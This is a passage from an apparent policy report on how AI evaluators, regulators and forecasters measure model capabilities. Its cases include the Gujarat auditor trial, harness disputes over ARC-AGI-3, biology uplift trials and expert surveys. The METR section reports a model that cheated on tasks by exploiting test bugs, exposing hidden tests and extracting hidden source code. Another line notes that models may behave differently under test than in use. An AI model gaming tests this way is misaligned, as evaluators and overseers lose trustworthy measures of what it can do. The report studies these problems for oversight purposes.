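The researchers assigned the scores, and no participant played a seller or decided what to hide, so the results concern how people read disclosures, not whether companies make them. The participants were mostly unfamiliar with the tasks, but experts do not clearly do better. In a study the paper cites, radiologists made better decisions when an AI system's signal was certain but failed to update their beliefs when it was uncertain.

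### Auditors whom the audited party pays

The best evidence on auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit from a private firm that they choose and pay themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years, in a randomised trial with 473 plants. About half stayed under the old rules. For the others, the trial changed four things:

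- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

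Near the end of the trial, the colleges also checked some plants under the old rules. The auditors had not known that this might happen. They had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the legal limit for suspended particles, an important air pollutant, but the checks found that 59 percent exceeded it.

The auditors' readings clustered in a narrow band just below the limit. Reporting such readings is probably less conspicuous than claiming very clean air and cheaper than taking proper samples. Under the old rules, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently did not take all the required readings.

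| | Plant chooses and pays | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Independent checks in the same band | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The reform therefore removed about 80 percent of the false reports of compliance. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution under the new one. This is good evidence of deliberate misreporting, because an auditor who could not measure pollution would have made similar mistakes under both systems.

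The reform also led plants to pollute less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that pollution from plants in the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than from the others. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The threat of penalties was credible because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the trial.

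The trial introduced the four changes together, so its results don't reveal which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that each would have been weak alone. For example, plants could undo higher pay with side payments, and checks would do little as long as a reputation for leniency brought auditors new business. The paper also gives some non-randomized evidence that linking pay to accuracy improved reporting further.

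Gujarat's pollution board cooperated with the trial. It approved the changes and had staff on the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. The factories might have changed less if the regulator had resisted the reform or not acted on the better reports.

### What carries over to AI evaluators

An evaluator that an AI company chooses and pays has the same conflict of interest as an auditor in Gujarat, because it may lose the next contract if its report is critical. The trial shows that such a conflict can corrupt most of a market despite rules against it. Gujarat's auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. The trial is not evidence that AI evaluators falsify results, and evaluators whose reputation depends on their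 independence may behave better.

The easiest lesson to apply is to compare what an audit costs with what the client pays for it. If an evaluator gets much less money or time than the agreed tests require, a regulator should ask which tests the evaluator left out, and can do so without suspecting anyone's motives.

Repeating a random share of an evaluator's tests should also work for AI, if done carefully. In Gujarat, the original and repeat tests measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods. AI test scores depend on tools and token budgets, so different results are evidence of dishonesty only if the second evaluator uses the same model version and set-up. But the second evaluator will then repeat any honest mistake in the first one's method. Regulators may therefore need both exact repeats to catch false reports and better-funded tests to catch shared errors.

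A bigger obstacle is that there may be too few reports and evaluators. An auditor who files ten false readings, each with an independent 20 percent chance of being checked, has an 89 percent chance of at least one check. With a single report, the chance is 20 percent, and an AI evaluator may produce only a few major reports a year. Regulators could check individual test results within each report to give them more to sample. Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers needed. For some AI tests, such as those in biology, there may be only a few qualified bodies, and a company would soon know them all.

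### Language models in the roles of developer and regulator

Some researchers have replaced the human participants with language models. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) gave three copies of one model the roles of developer, regulator and user. They used GPT-4o in some games and Mistral Large in others. The developer could build safe or unsafe AI, the regulator could be strict or lenient, and the user could adopt the AI or refuse it. The prompts described the payoffs, and the players could not communicate.

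If the user adopts the AI, the game is close to an inspection game. The developer gets 3.5 for safe AI. It gets 4 for unsafe AI if the regulator is lenient and 2.5 if the regulator is strict. The user gets 4 from safe AI, 0 from refusing, and either 0.8 or −0.4 from unsafe AI, depending on the version of the game.

With these numbers, users do better by adopting in the first version whatever the others do, and in the second as long as the chance of safe AI is above 1 in 11. Yet when GPT-4o played the users in single-round games, it mostly refused to adopt. The main exception was in the first version when regulation cost little and the reward for catching unsafe developers was medium, where outcomes with trust and compliance also appeared.

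The standard model from evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population, usually predicts instead that users adopt AI, developers cut corners and regulators ignore it. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o based its choices on both the payoffs and patterns from its training data, which reflect the public's partial distrust of AI.

The results also depended on the model. In another set of games, users could make their trust conditional on the regulator's reputation for strictness. This promoted trust, strict regulation and safe development in single-round games with GPT-4o, but produced little trust with Mistral Large. Testing only one of the two models could have led to a confident and possibly wrong conclusion about conditional trust.

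Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) added a fourth player, representing journalists and other commentators, in *Media and responsible AI governance*. This player can pay to investigate developers and give users a correct recommendation, or skip the investigation and risk misleading them. If it investigates and users follow its recommendation, developers earn nothing from unsafe AI, even when the regulator is lenient. Balabanova and colleagues therefore describe the media as a possible form of "soft" regulation.

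This works only if investigating is worthwhile for the commentator. Let *c* be the cost of an investigation, *p* the chance that an uninformed recommendation is wrong, *b* the reputational gain from being right and *w* the reputational loss from being wrong. When users follow recommendations, the payoffs in the paper imply that the commentator investigates if

*c* < *p* × (*b* + *w*).

If nearly all AI products were safe, a commentator who recommended everything would seldom be wrong, and investigations would no longer be worthwhile. A regulator faces the same difficulty when every developer reports fully.

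The formula comes from the game, and its value does not depend on any language model. The simulations show how GPT-4o and Mistral Large respond to certain prompts. They are not evidence of how companies, officials or journalists behave; for example, a model playing a developer has no investors and faces no fine. The results could be relevant if officials or companies used such models to help draft rules, but newer models may respond quite differently.

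### Agreement and conflict with the theory of disclosure

The theory describes the informed party well, but its audience less well. Senders in the laboratory withheld bad news roughly as much as their audience let them, and auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly when they were rewarded for it. But the receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment were too trusting, which benefited senders with something to hide.

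Gujarat's pollution board, by contrast, distrusted the audits. After years of experience with them, it believed that inaccurate reporting made them useless for enforcement, and it reviewed them mostly as a formality. That scepticism did not lead to honest disclosure. In theory, unraveling requires proof, and a clean factory had none to offer because an honest report looked the same as one that a dirty factory had bought. Random assignment of auditors and independent checks made the reports more credible, and factories then polluted less. The basic models of disclosure leave out this effect because they treat the sender's quality as fixed.

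The AI market experiment conflicts with a different assumption, that people who receive good information will use it. Participants with full information still turned down the better choice 42 percent of the time. Similarly, a regulator might learn what a model can do from a disclosure and be no more likely to act.

That experiment also provides some evidence on honest mistakes. Erlei and colleagues repeatedly asked participants how many lemons they thought the pool contained. People overestimated the number when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and their estimates did not significantly improve over 30 rounds. Self-confirming equilibrium could explain the overestimates, since someone who expects lemons and answers alone learns nothing about the systems. It does not explain the underestimates, because people who made them kept delegating and kept receiving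 wrong answers that should have corrected them. Their behavior is closer to Berk-Nash equilibrium, where a mistaken belief can survive contrary evidence.

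## Measurements of the same model by different parties

In the AI market experiment, everyone who saw a system's accuracy score saw the same number, but real models have no single score. During 2026, competent testers published results for the same model that differed by factors of two, three, and more than twenty. The testers themselves explained much of the difference, and all of these cases could have occurred without anyone lying.

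### Counting the attempts in which a model cheated

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in June. It summarizes such tests with a 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, the horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running.

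METR got three very different time horizons because GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, meaning it exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task forbids. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained code that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

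| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

If the estimate of 11.3 hours is right, the model is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. If the estimate of 270 hours is right, it could do nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

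A few long tasks can move the estimate this far. Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten tasks at each of three lengths.

| Human time per task | Honest successes | Cheating attempts | Honest failures | Success rate if cheating counts as failure | If left out | If it counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 8 | 0 | 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 3 | 3 | 40% | 57% | 70% |
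| 64 hours | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10% | 25% | 70% |

If the tester counts cheating as failure, the model's success rate drops below half for tasks between 4 and 16 hours long. If the tester excludes attempts that involve cheating, the rate drops below half between 16 and 64 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate never drops below half, so the horizon lies beyond the longest task and the tester can only extrapolate it.

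Each rule for scoring cheating assumes something about how the model would have done if it had not cheated. Counting cheating as failure assumes it would always have failed, and counting it as success assumes it would always have succeeded. Leaving the attempts out assumes the tasks it cheated on were no harder for it than others of the same length, which is doubtful if it cheats when it is stuck.

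METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and the upper bound of the resulting interval is almost 900 times the lower bound. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR's interval was 75 to 350 minutes, a ratio of less than five.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This is a reasonable way to judge a model when the main test fails, but it made the outside check partly dependent on the developer's own evidence.

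Better tests could narrow the gap. METR believes the prompts and exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so an evaluator could fix the bugs, rewrite the instructions and run the tasks again. A regulator would still have to decide what cheating shows about a model's abilities, because a model that fakes its results is no use for automating research, but one that finds a loophole its testers overlooked may be good at breaking into computers.

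### One model under two harnesses

A developer and the ARC Prize Foundation disagreed over ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The foundation runs the benchmark and scores models by how few actions they need compared with humans. The disagreement was caused by the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember from one step to the next.

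GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had done well at other games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

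OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises older material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public set of games with the official harness. With OpenAI's settings, it scored 38.3 percent and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent. The comparison is unusually clean because the model and the games were the same and only a few settings differed.

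Both positions are reasonable. ARC Prize wants one simple harness for every company's models, to make comparisons fair and weaknesses visible. OpenAI wants testers to use the settings its customers get in ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI also benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* supported its technical explanation with results for a later model under both conditions. The "Standard" harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it selects, while the "Provider Adapter" harness preserves its reasoning and uses compaction.

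| Reasoning effort setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize published the two best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, on the same day. They come from different effort settings, but at maximum effort the gap is still 36 points. OpenAI gave the score as 99.9 percent in its launch announcement. Many people then compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. A reader of that comparison would credit the new model with an improvement that came partly from the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own launch coverage made the same mistake.

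The Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $17,300 for a run at maximum effort, compared with $26,100 under the Standard harness. Anyone using the model, including an attacker, would therefore choose this higher-scoring set-up. For a regulator worried about misuse, the higher score is probably the better guide, even if the lower one is better for ranking companies. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure dangerous capabilities, and ARC Prize says the benchmark's closed, predictable games do not represent the complexity of the real world.

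AISI makes a similar trade-off between comparability and full performance. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task on a set of short hacking problems, and says this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time even with the limit.

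### A model that changes between tests

AISI's first reported result for Mythos Preview on the 32-step network attack, 3 completed runs out of 10, came from an earlier version of the model. In May 2026, AISI reported that the newer version completed 6 of 10 runs on the same network and 3 of 10 on the industrial network.

With only ten runs, chance alone would put the newer version at least this far ahead about 18 percent of the time if both versions were equally good at the 32-step attack. The success on the industrial network makes a real improvement much more likely, and AISI concluded that its estimates can change meaningfully with later versions of the same model.

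The two versions also confused the public debate. Some people saw Mythos Preview as a leap, while others thought it no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In June, the research organisation Epoch AI examined this disagreement in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that some of the benchmark results came from an early internal version, which was close to GPT-5.5. The companies in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, had a much stronger version from 7 April. For several weeks, therefore, AISI's published figure described a weaker model than the one these companies were using.

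Some of the benchmarks were also too easy to separate the two models, which both scored near the maximum. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, including newer and harder ones. It estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend (90 percent interval 3 to 13) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). The intervals overlap, which leaves some room for disagreement about the size of the lead.

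An evaluator who tests before release almost always tests an unfinished model. A regulator that receives the result should ask which version the evaluator tested, whether the developer trained the model further afterwards, and whether anyone repeated the most important tests on the released version.

### From test scores to real effects

People who use the same version of a model on real work can also judge it differently. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers at finding flaws in its software. The maintainers of curl, a widely used code library, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from it, and their lead saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Both judgements may be right, because other AI scanners had reportedly already searched curl's code, leaving less to find.

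Across 21 organisations, newly recorded serious flaws exceeded the 2025 level by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. These totals do not show how much of the rise came from the model's skill, because Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, which may also have increased the amount of searching.

An experiment can separate the two by giving some people the model and others the same amount of time without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that mimic the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google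 and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

The study mainly measured how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus. Four of 77 people did so with AI (5.2 percent) and five of 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times what it was without AI.

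The researchers had planned for success rates of 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. A regulator who reads "no significant difference" as "no effect" would make the mistake described earlier for failed capability tests.

Other results from the trial slightly favour AI. Of the people with AI, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight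 than the planned one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The same generation of models helped novices far more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people biology problems to solve with or without AI. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two studies used several of the same models, but this one measured right answers, while the other measured finished laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work, and describes the laboratory evidence as mixed.

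Users also differ in how much they get out of a model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices using them. In the laboratory study, 40 percent of participants with AI never uploaded an image to the model. A more skilled user or a newer model could therefore do better than either study found. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

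Developers may choose a different comparison. Reflection had novices plan the reconstruction of a virus with either its own Beam model or Kimi K3, a competing model, and marked the plans against a checklist. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the Beam group scored lower, that nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and that the test therefore does not capture practical skill or whether the plans would work. Reflection wanted to know how much releasing Beam would add to the existing risk, while Hong and colleagues wanted to know how much AI adds to what people can do with the internet alone. A new model could add nothing to the risk from existing models and still make novices much more capable than the internet alone would, so a company and a regulator could each quote a correct figure and reach opposite conclusions.

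Models may also behave differently in tests than they do in use, as Kovařík and colleagues warn.

### What evaluators miss with limited access

An outside evaluator can use a sensible test and still miss a dangerous ability, a result called a false negative. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) trace many false negatives to limits on what the developer lets the evaluator see and do, and they propose three levels of access.

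| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send queries and read the output | Minimal | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: see some internal values and train the model further on chosen data | Substantial | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: see and change the internals, and direct further training freely | Comprehensive | Step changes, or when a release depends on the result |

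Evaluators with black-box access can miss dangerous abilities because they can try only a small share of the possible queries. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 500 times has a 61 percent chance of never seeing it, but a criminal who asks 10,000 times will almost certainly get it. An evaluator with grey-box access can read the probabilities the model assigns to each next word and so estimate the risk directly. Further training can bring out abilities that prompts do not reach, and changes to the model's internals can sometimes reveal abilities that both prompting and further training miss.

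Information about a model helps evaluators interpret its failures. If the model declines a question about pathogens, it may lack the knowledge, or the developer may have instructed it not to answer. An evaluator who has read the instructions is more likely to know which. More access can also keep evaluators from overestimating a model (a false positive), because they can repeat tests that gave surprising results and better understand the test conditions.

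Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually don't have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. NPR reported that SecureBio narrowed the scope of its hurried assessment of Astra. But Charnock and colleagues also point out that during a longer test of 20 business days, a model may change so much that the evaluator's version no longer matches the one released. This problem complicated the early results for Mythos Preview.

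Charnock and colleagues base their argument on earlier studies and discussions with experts, not on a new experiment comparing the levels of access. The argument gives good reasons to expect fewer misses with deeper access, but a regulator cannot use it to work out how many fewer. Deeper access takes up the developer's staff time and increases the risk of leaks. Charnock and colleagues think technical controls and confidentiality agreements can mostly contain that risk.

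Confidentiality agreements also affect what the public learns. For the test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the model's unedited reasoning and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. In return, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

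### Which gaps more access would close

| Case | Results | Main cause | Most useful remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, network attack | 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 | Different versions | Access to the version that customers get |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, time horizon | 11.3, 71 and over 270 hours | Scoring of cheating | Tasks that are harder to cheat on, and an agreed scoring rule |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, games | 13.3% and 38.3%; 62.7% and 99.9% | What the harness lets the model remember | Publication of both results with labels |
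| Mid-2025 models, novices in biology | About 1.4 times and 4.2 times | Laboratory or computer tasks | Larger laboratory trials |

More access would have closed the gap between different parties' measurements of Mythos Preview. Anthropic has since promised one outside firm employee-like access, which could let an evaluator follow a model through successive versions. More access also helps when an evaluator suspects that a model failed because of refusals, a short deadline or weak elicitation.

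Access to the models' internals would have done little for the other cases. METR already knew which attempts involved cheating, and the biologists needed more participants and time. OpenAI and ARC Prize could each run the other's settings. They disagreed about whether a test should measure a model under uniform conditions or as its customers use it, and more evidence about the model can't settle that. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of result with clear labels.

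A regulator can't always leave conflicting measurements unresolved, because it has to decide whether a model exceeds a capability threshold. Suppose a law imposed stricter duties on any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. On METR's estimates, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt if cheating counts as failure and covered under either of the other two scoring rules. A company may choose the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but the law would have to specify the scoring rule, the harness, the token budget and the version to test. It would be best to settle these before anyone knows the results, since afterwards each side will know which rule favours it.

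## Surveys and forecasts: how far beliefs about capabilities differ

In 2025 and 2026, researchers surveyed experts, skilled forecasters, the public and US security officials about their beliefs on AI. None of these surveys compares developers with regulators, and most of the questions concern future models, but the answers show how much well-informed people can disagree about how AI will develop.

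### Forecasts of task length

The Forecasting Research Institute has run a large panel on AI since June 2025. The panel includes experts such as AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, as well as members of the public and superforecasters, people who made unusually accurate predictions in geopolitical tournaments. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

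The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a survey conducted between 20 April and 11 May. Panelists forecast METR's time horizon for software tasks at a success rate of 80 percent instead of the usual 50. The longest such horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for 8-hour tasks | Implied doubling time until the end of 2026 | Implied doubling time afterwards |
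|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 34 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 15 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 89 months |

The last two columns are rough calculations from the medians and use the middle of the year in the third column as the date. All three groups expected fast growth for the rest of 2026 and slower growth after that, but they disagreed widely about how much slower. This looks like a difference in priors, since recent test results cannot show how long a trend will last. The public may also know less about those results.

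While the survey was still open, METR published an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That already exceeded the public's year-end forecast and nearly reached the other two forecasts.

### Two surveys, two definitions of general AI

The same panelists forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Under the institute's stricter definition, the system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

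The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median forecast for when is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Someone who holds both of the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5), and the chance would reach 50 percent in the late 2050s.

US national security practitioners gave a much earlier date. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 of them for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The respondents' median best guess for "AGI-like" systems was 2032, and 80 percent expected them by 2035. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this as close to professional forecasts, but the forecasts they cite come from a forecasting model and a question about "weakly general" AI, not from the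 panel above.

The two groups forecast different milestones, so the 18 years between 2032 and 2050 do not measure how far they disagree. The practitioners' questionnaire defined AGI-like systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, with no condition about price or sale. Other forecasters use other milestones. One in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

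For the institute's AGI question, panelists also predict what other panelists will think, so their answers are easy to misread. For an earlier question about 2030, panelists estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description. A panelist who answered 25 percent might have been certain that three-quarters of the panel would choose something else, so the answer does not mean a 25 percent chance of rapid progress. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after a reader pointed out this error.

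### Experts have underestimated benchmark progress

In November and December 2025, the panel predicted AI scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

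A comment under the post cautions that the 33 percent was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had together already solved three. A model that solved such problems 14 percent of the time would get five or more right in about 5 percent of attempts at the set, and if several such models tried it, the chance that at least one would do so is higher.

Other forecasts also underestimated AI progress, which makes bad luck a less convincing explanation. In an earlier study, summarised by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), experts gave probabilities of 21, 25 and 43.5 percent to the scores that AI later reached on three other benchmarks. Superforecasters underestimated progress even more. None of these misses is remarkable alone, and they are not independent, because a general advance in AI raises all three scores.

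The institute's study of biological risk comes closer to measuring beliefs about existing models. Most of the biosecurity experts expected AI to cross one important threshold in 2030 or later, but it did so in early 2025. A regulator that had relied on their forecasts could have dismissed a correct test result.

Forecasts also vary widely within each group, which the median does not show. On the programming benchmark, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60 percent by 2030, nearly double the median expert's figure. A regulator that takes expert advice should therefore ask for the spread of opinion as well as the median. Forecasters who underestimate benchmark scores can still be right about real-world effects, since high scores do not always lead to useful work.

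### Developers' claims and sceptics' reasons

Many people inside the companies think AI could soon take over much of AI research. In an open letter from summer 2026, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at frontier AI companies warn of "a real risk" that development will accelerate beyond human understanding or control, and ask for tools to pace automated AI development. "A real risk" could mean 5 percent or 50 percent, so the letter is hard to compare with the panel's forecasts.

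Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has predicted billion-dollar companies with ten employees "pretty soon". The Forecasting Research Institute compares this with a question it asked its panel about companies worth at least $10 billion with at most five employees. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that three such companies will exist by the end of 2032, and a 5 percent chance by the end of 2027. The panel seems far more cautious than Altman partly because its question required ten times the value with half the staff.

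Sceptics give several reasons for expecting less. Some of the security practitioners consider language models too unreliable to use without detailed human checking, and others think the community overestimates the economic gains so far. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues add that models forget earlier skills when trained on new data and adapt poorly to complex environments. Some panelists think a financial bubble explains the high valuations and the rush to build data centres. CMS's *Yan LeCun in conversation with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a January session at which UK parliamentarians heard directly from LeCun, a leading AI scientist who doubts that language models will reach human-level intelligence.

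A company's forecast is also a message to investors and regulators. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist's remark that some of the grandest claims may be made "with at least one eye on marketing". A bold forecast can attract money at little risk, because nobody can check it until the date arrives. It can also invite regulation, or help a company argue that governments should work closely with it, so outsiders can't correct a company's forecast simply by lowering it. The employees' letter is somewhat better evidence of sincere belief, because a slower pace could hurt the signatories' employers, though a company already in the lead might benefit.

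### What officials say about present models

Only Tkeshelashvili and colleagues appear to have recently surveyed a large group of officials about existing capabilities. Of the 42 people who answered the survey's cybersecurity section, 92 percent said AI agents can already find software vulnerabilities on their own, and 82 percent said agents match human experts on specific tasks.

Respondents were less united about biology. Of the 25 people who answered that section, 33 percent said AI already meaningfully increases the risk of bioweapon development, 37 percent expected it to within two to three years, and 12 percent thought it unlikely ever to do so. They broadly agreed that AI can design pathogens but disagreed about whether this matters when growing and spreading a pathogen remains so hard. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*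 (Mauro, 2026) quotes a speaker at the launch who said that 70 percent see the risk as already present. That figure combines the first two groups and is more than double the 33 percent who held that view.

These practitioners are not a representative sample of regulators. The researchers found them through professional networks, and 111 of the 350 people they invited took part. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey. The 87 percent with US government experience include former officials, and only 9 percent of those had worked at the Department of Commerce, which includes the national standards institute. The survey closed just before OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and the break-in may have changed some minds.

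Many respondents said that the government cannot test AI systems independently and has to rely on what vendors tell it. If so, some of what officials believe comes from developers, and agreement between the two groups is weak evidence that either is right.

### Inferring beliefs from words and votes

There appears to be no good published survey from 2025 or 2026 of what legislators or their staff think current models can do, or when they expect more capable ones. The available surveys ask about other things:

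- **Ohio legislators:** Forty answered six questions about AI use and policy, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026).
- **US state legislators:** Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, uses answers from 129 of them to study partisanship.
- **Congressional aides:** HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 57 percent want a mix of federal and state rules.
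- **UK members of Parliament:** Carter, in *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do*, describes a poll of over 100 about which uses of AI they trust.

The beliefs of most regulators and legislators can therefore only be inferred from what they say and do. *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026) examines public statements by members of Congress and finds that awareness of AGI is neither partisan nor widespread. It also warns that such summaries are subjective and noisy, and that politicians often change their minds.

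Even a clear statement about AI can be consistent with very different beliefs about its capabilities. The UK minister Narayan (2026) said in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that there is considerable uncertainty about AGI but that its possibility "must be taken seriously". Someone could say this whether they put the chance of AGI arriving this decade at 5 percent or 80 percent. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a congressional roundtable where one member worried that federal workers were giving chatbots sensitive data, which is a danger even if the chatbots are not very capable.

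Votes are ambiguous too. Suppose an official supports a rule when

probability of danger × harm > cost of the rule.

If the rule's cost is 1, an official who puts the harm at 10 supports the rule when they think the probability of harm is above 10 percent, while one who puts the harm at 2 needs a probability above 50 percent. The two could therefore cast the same vote even if the first believes the probability is 15 percent and the second believes it is 60 percent.

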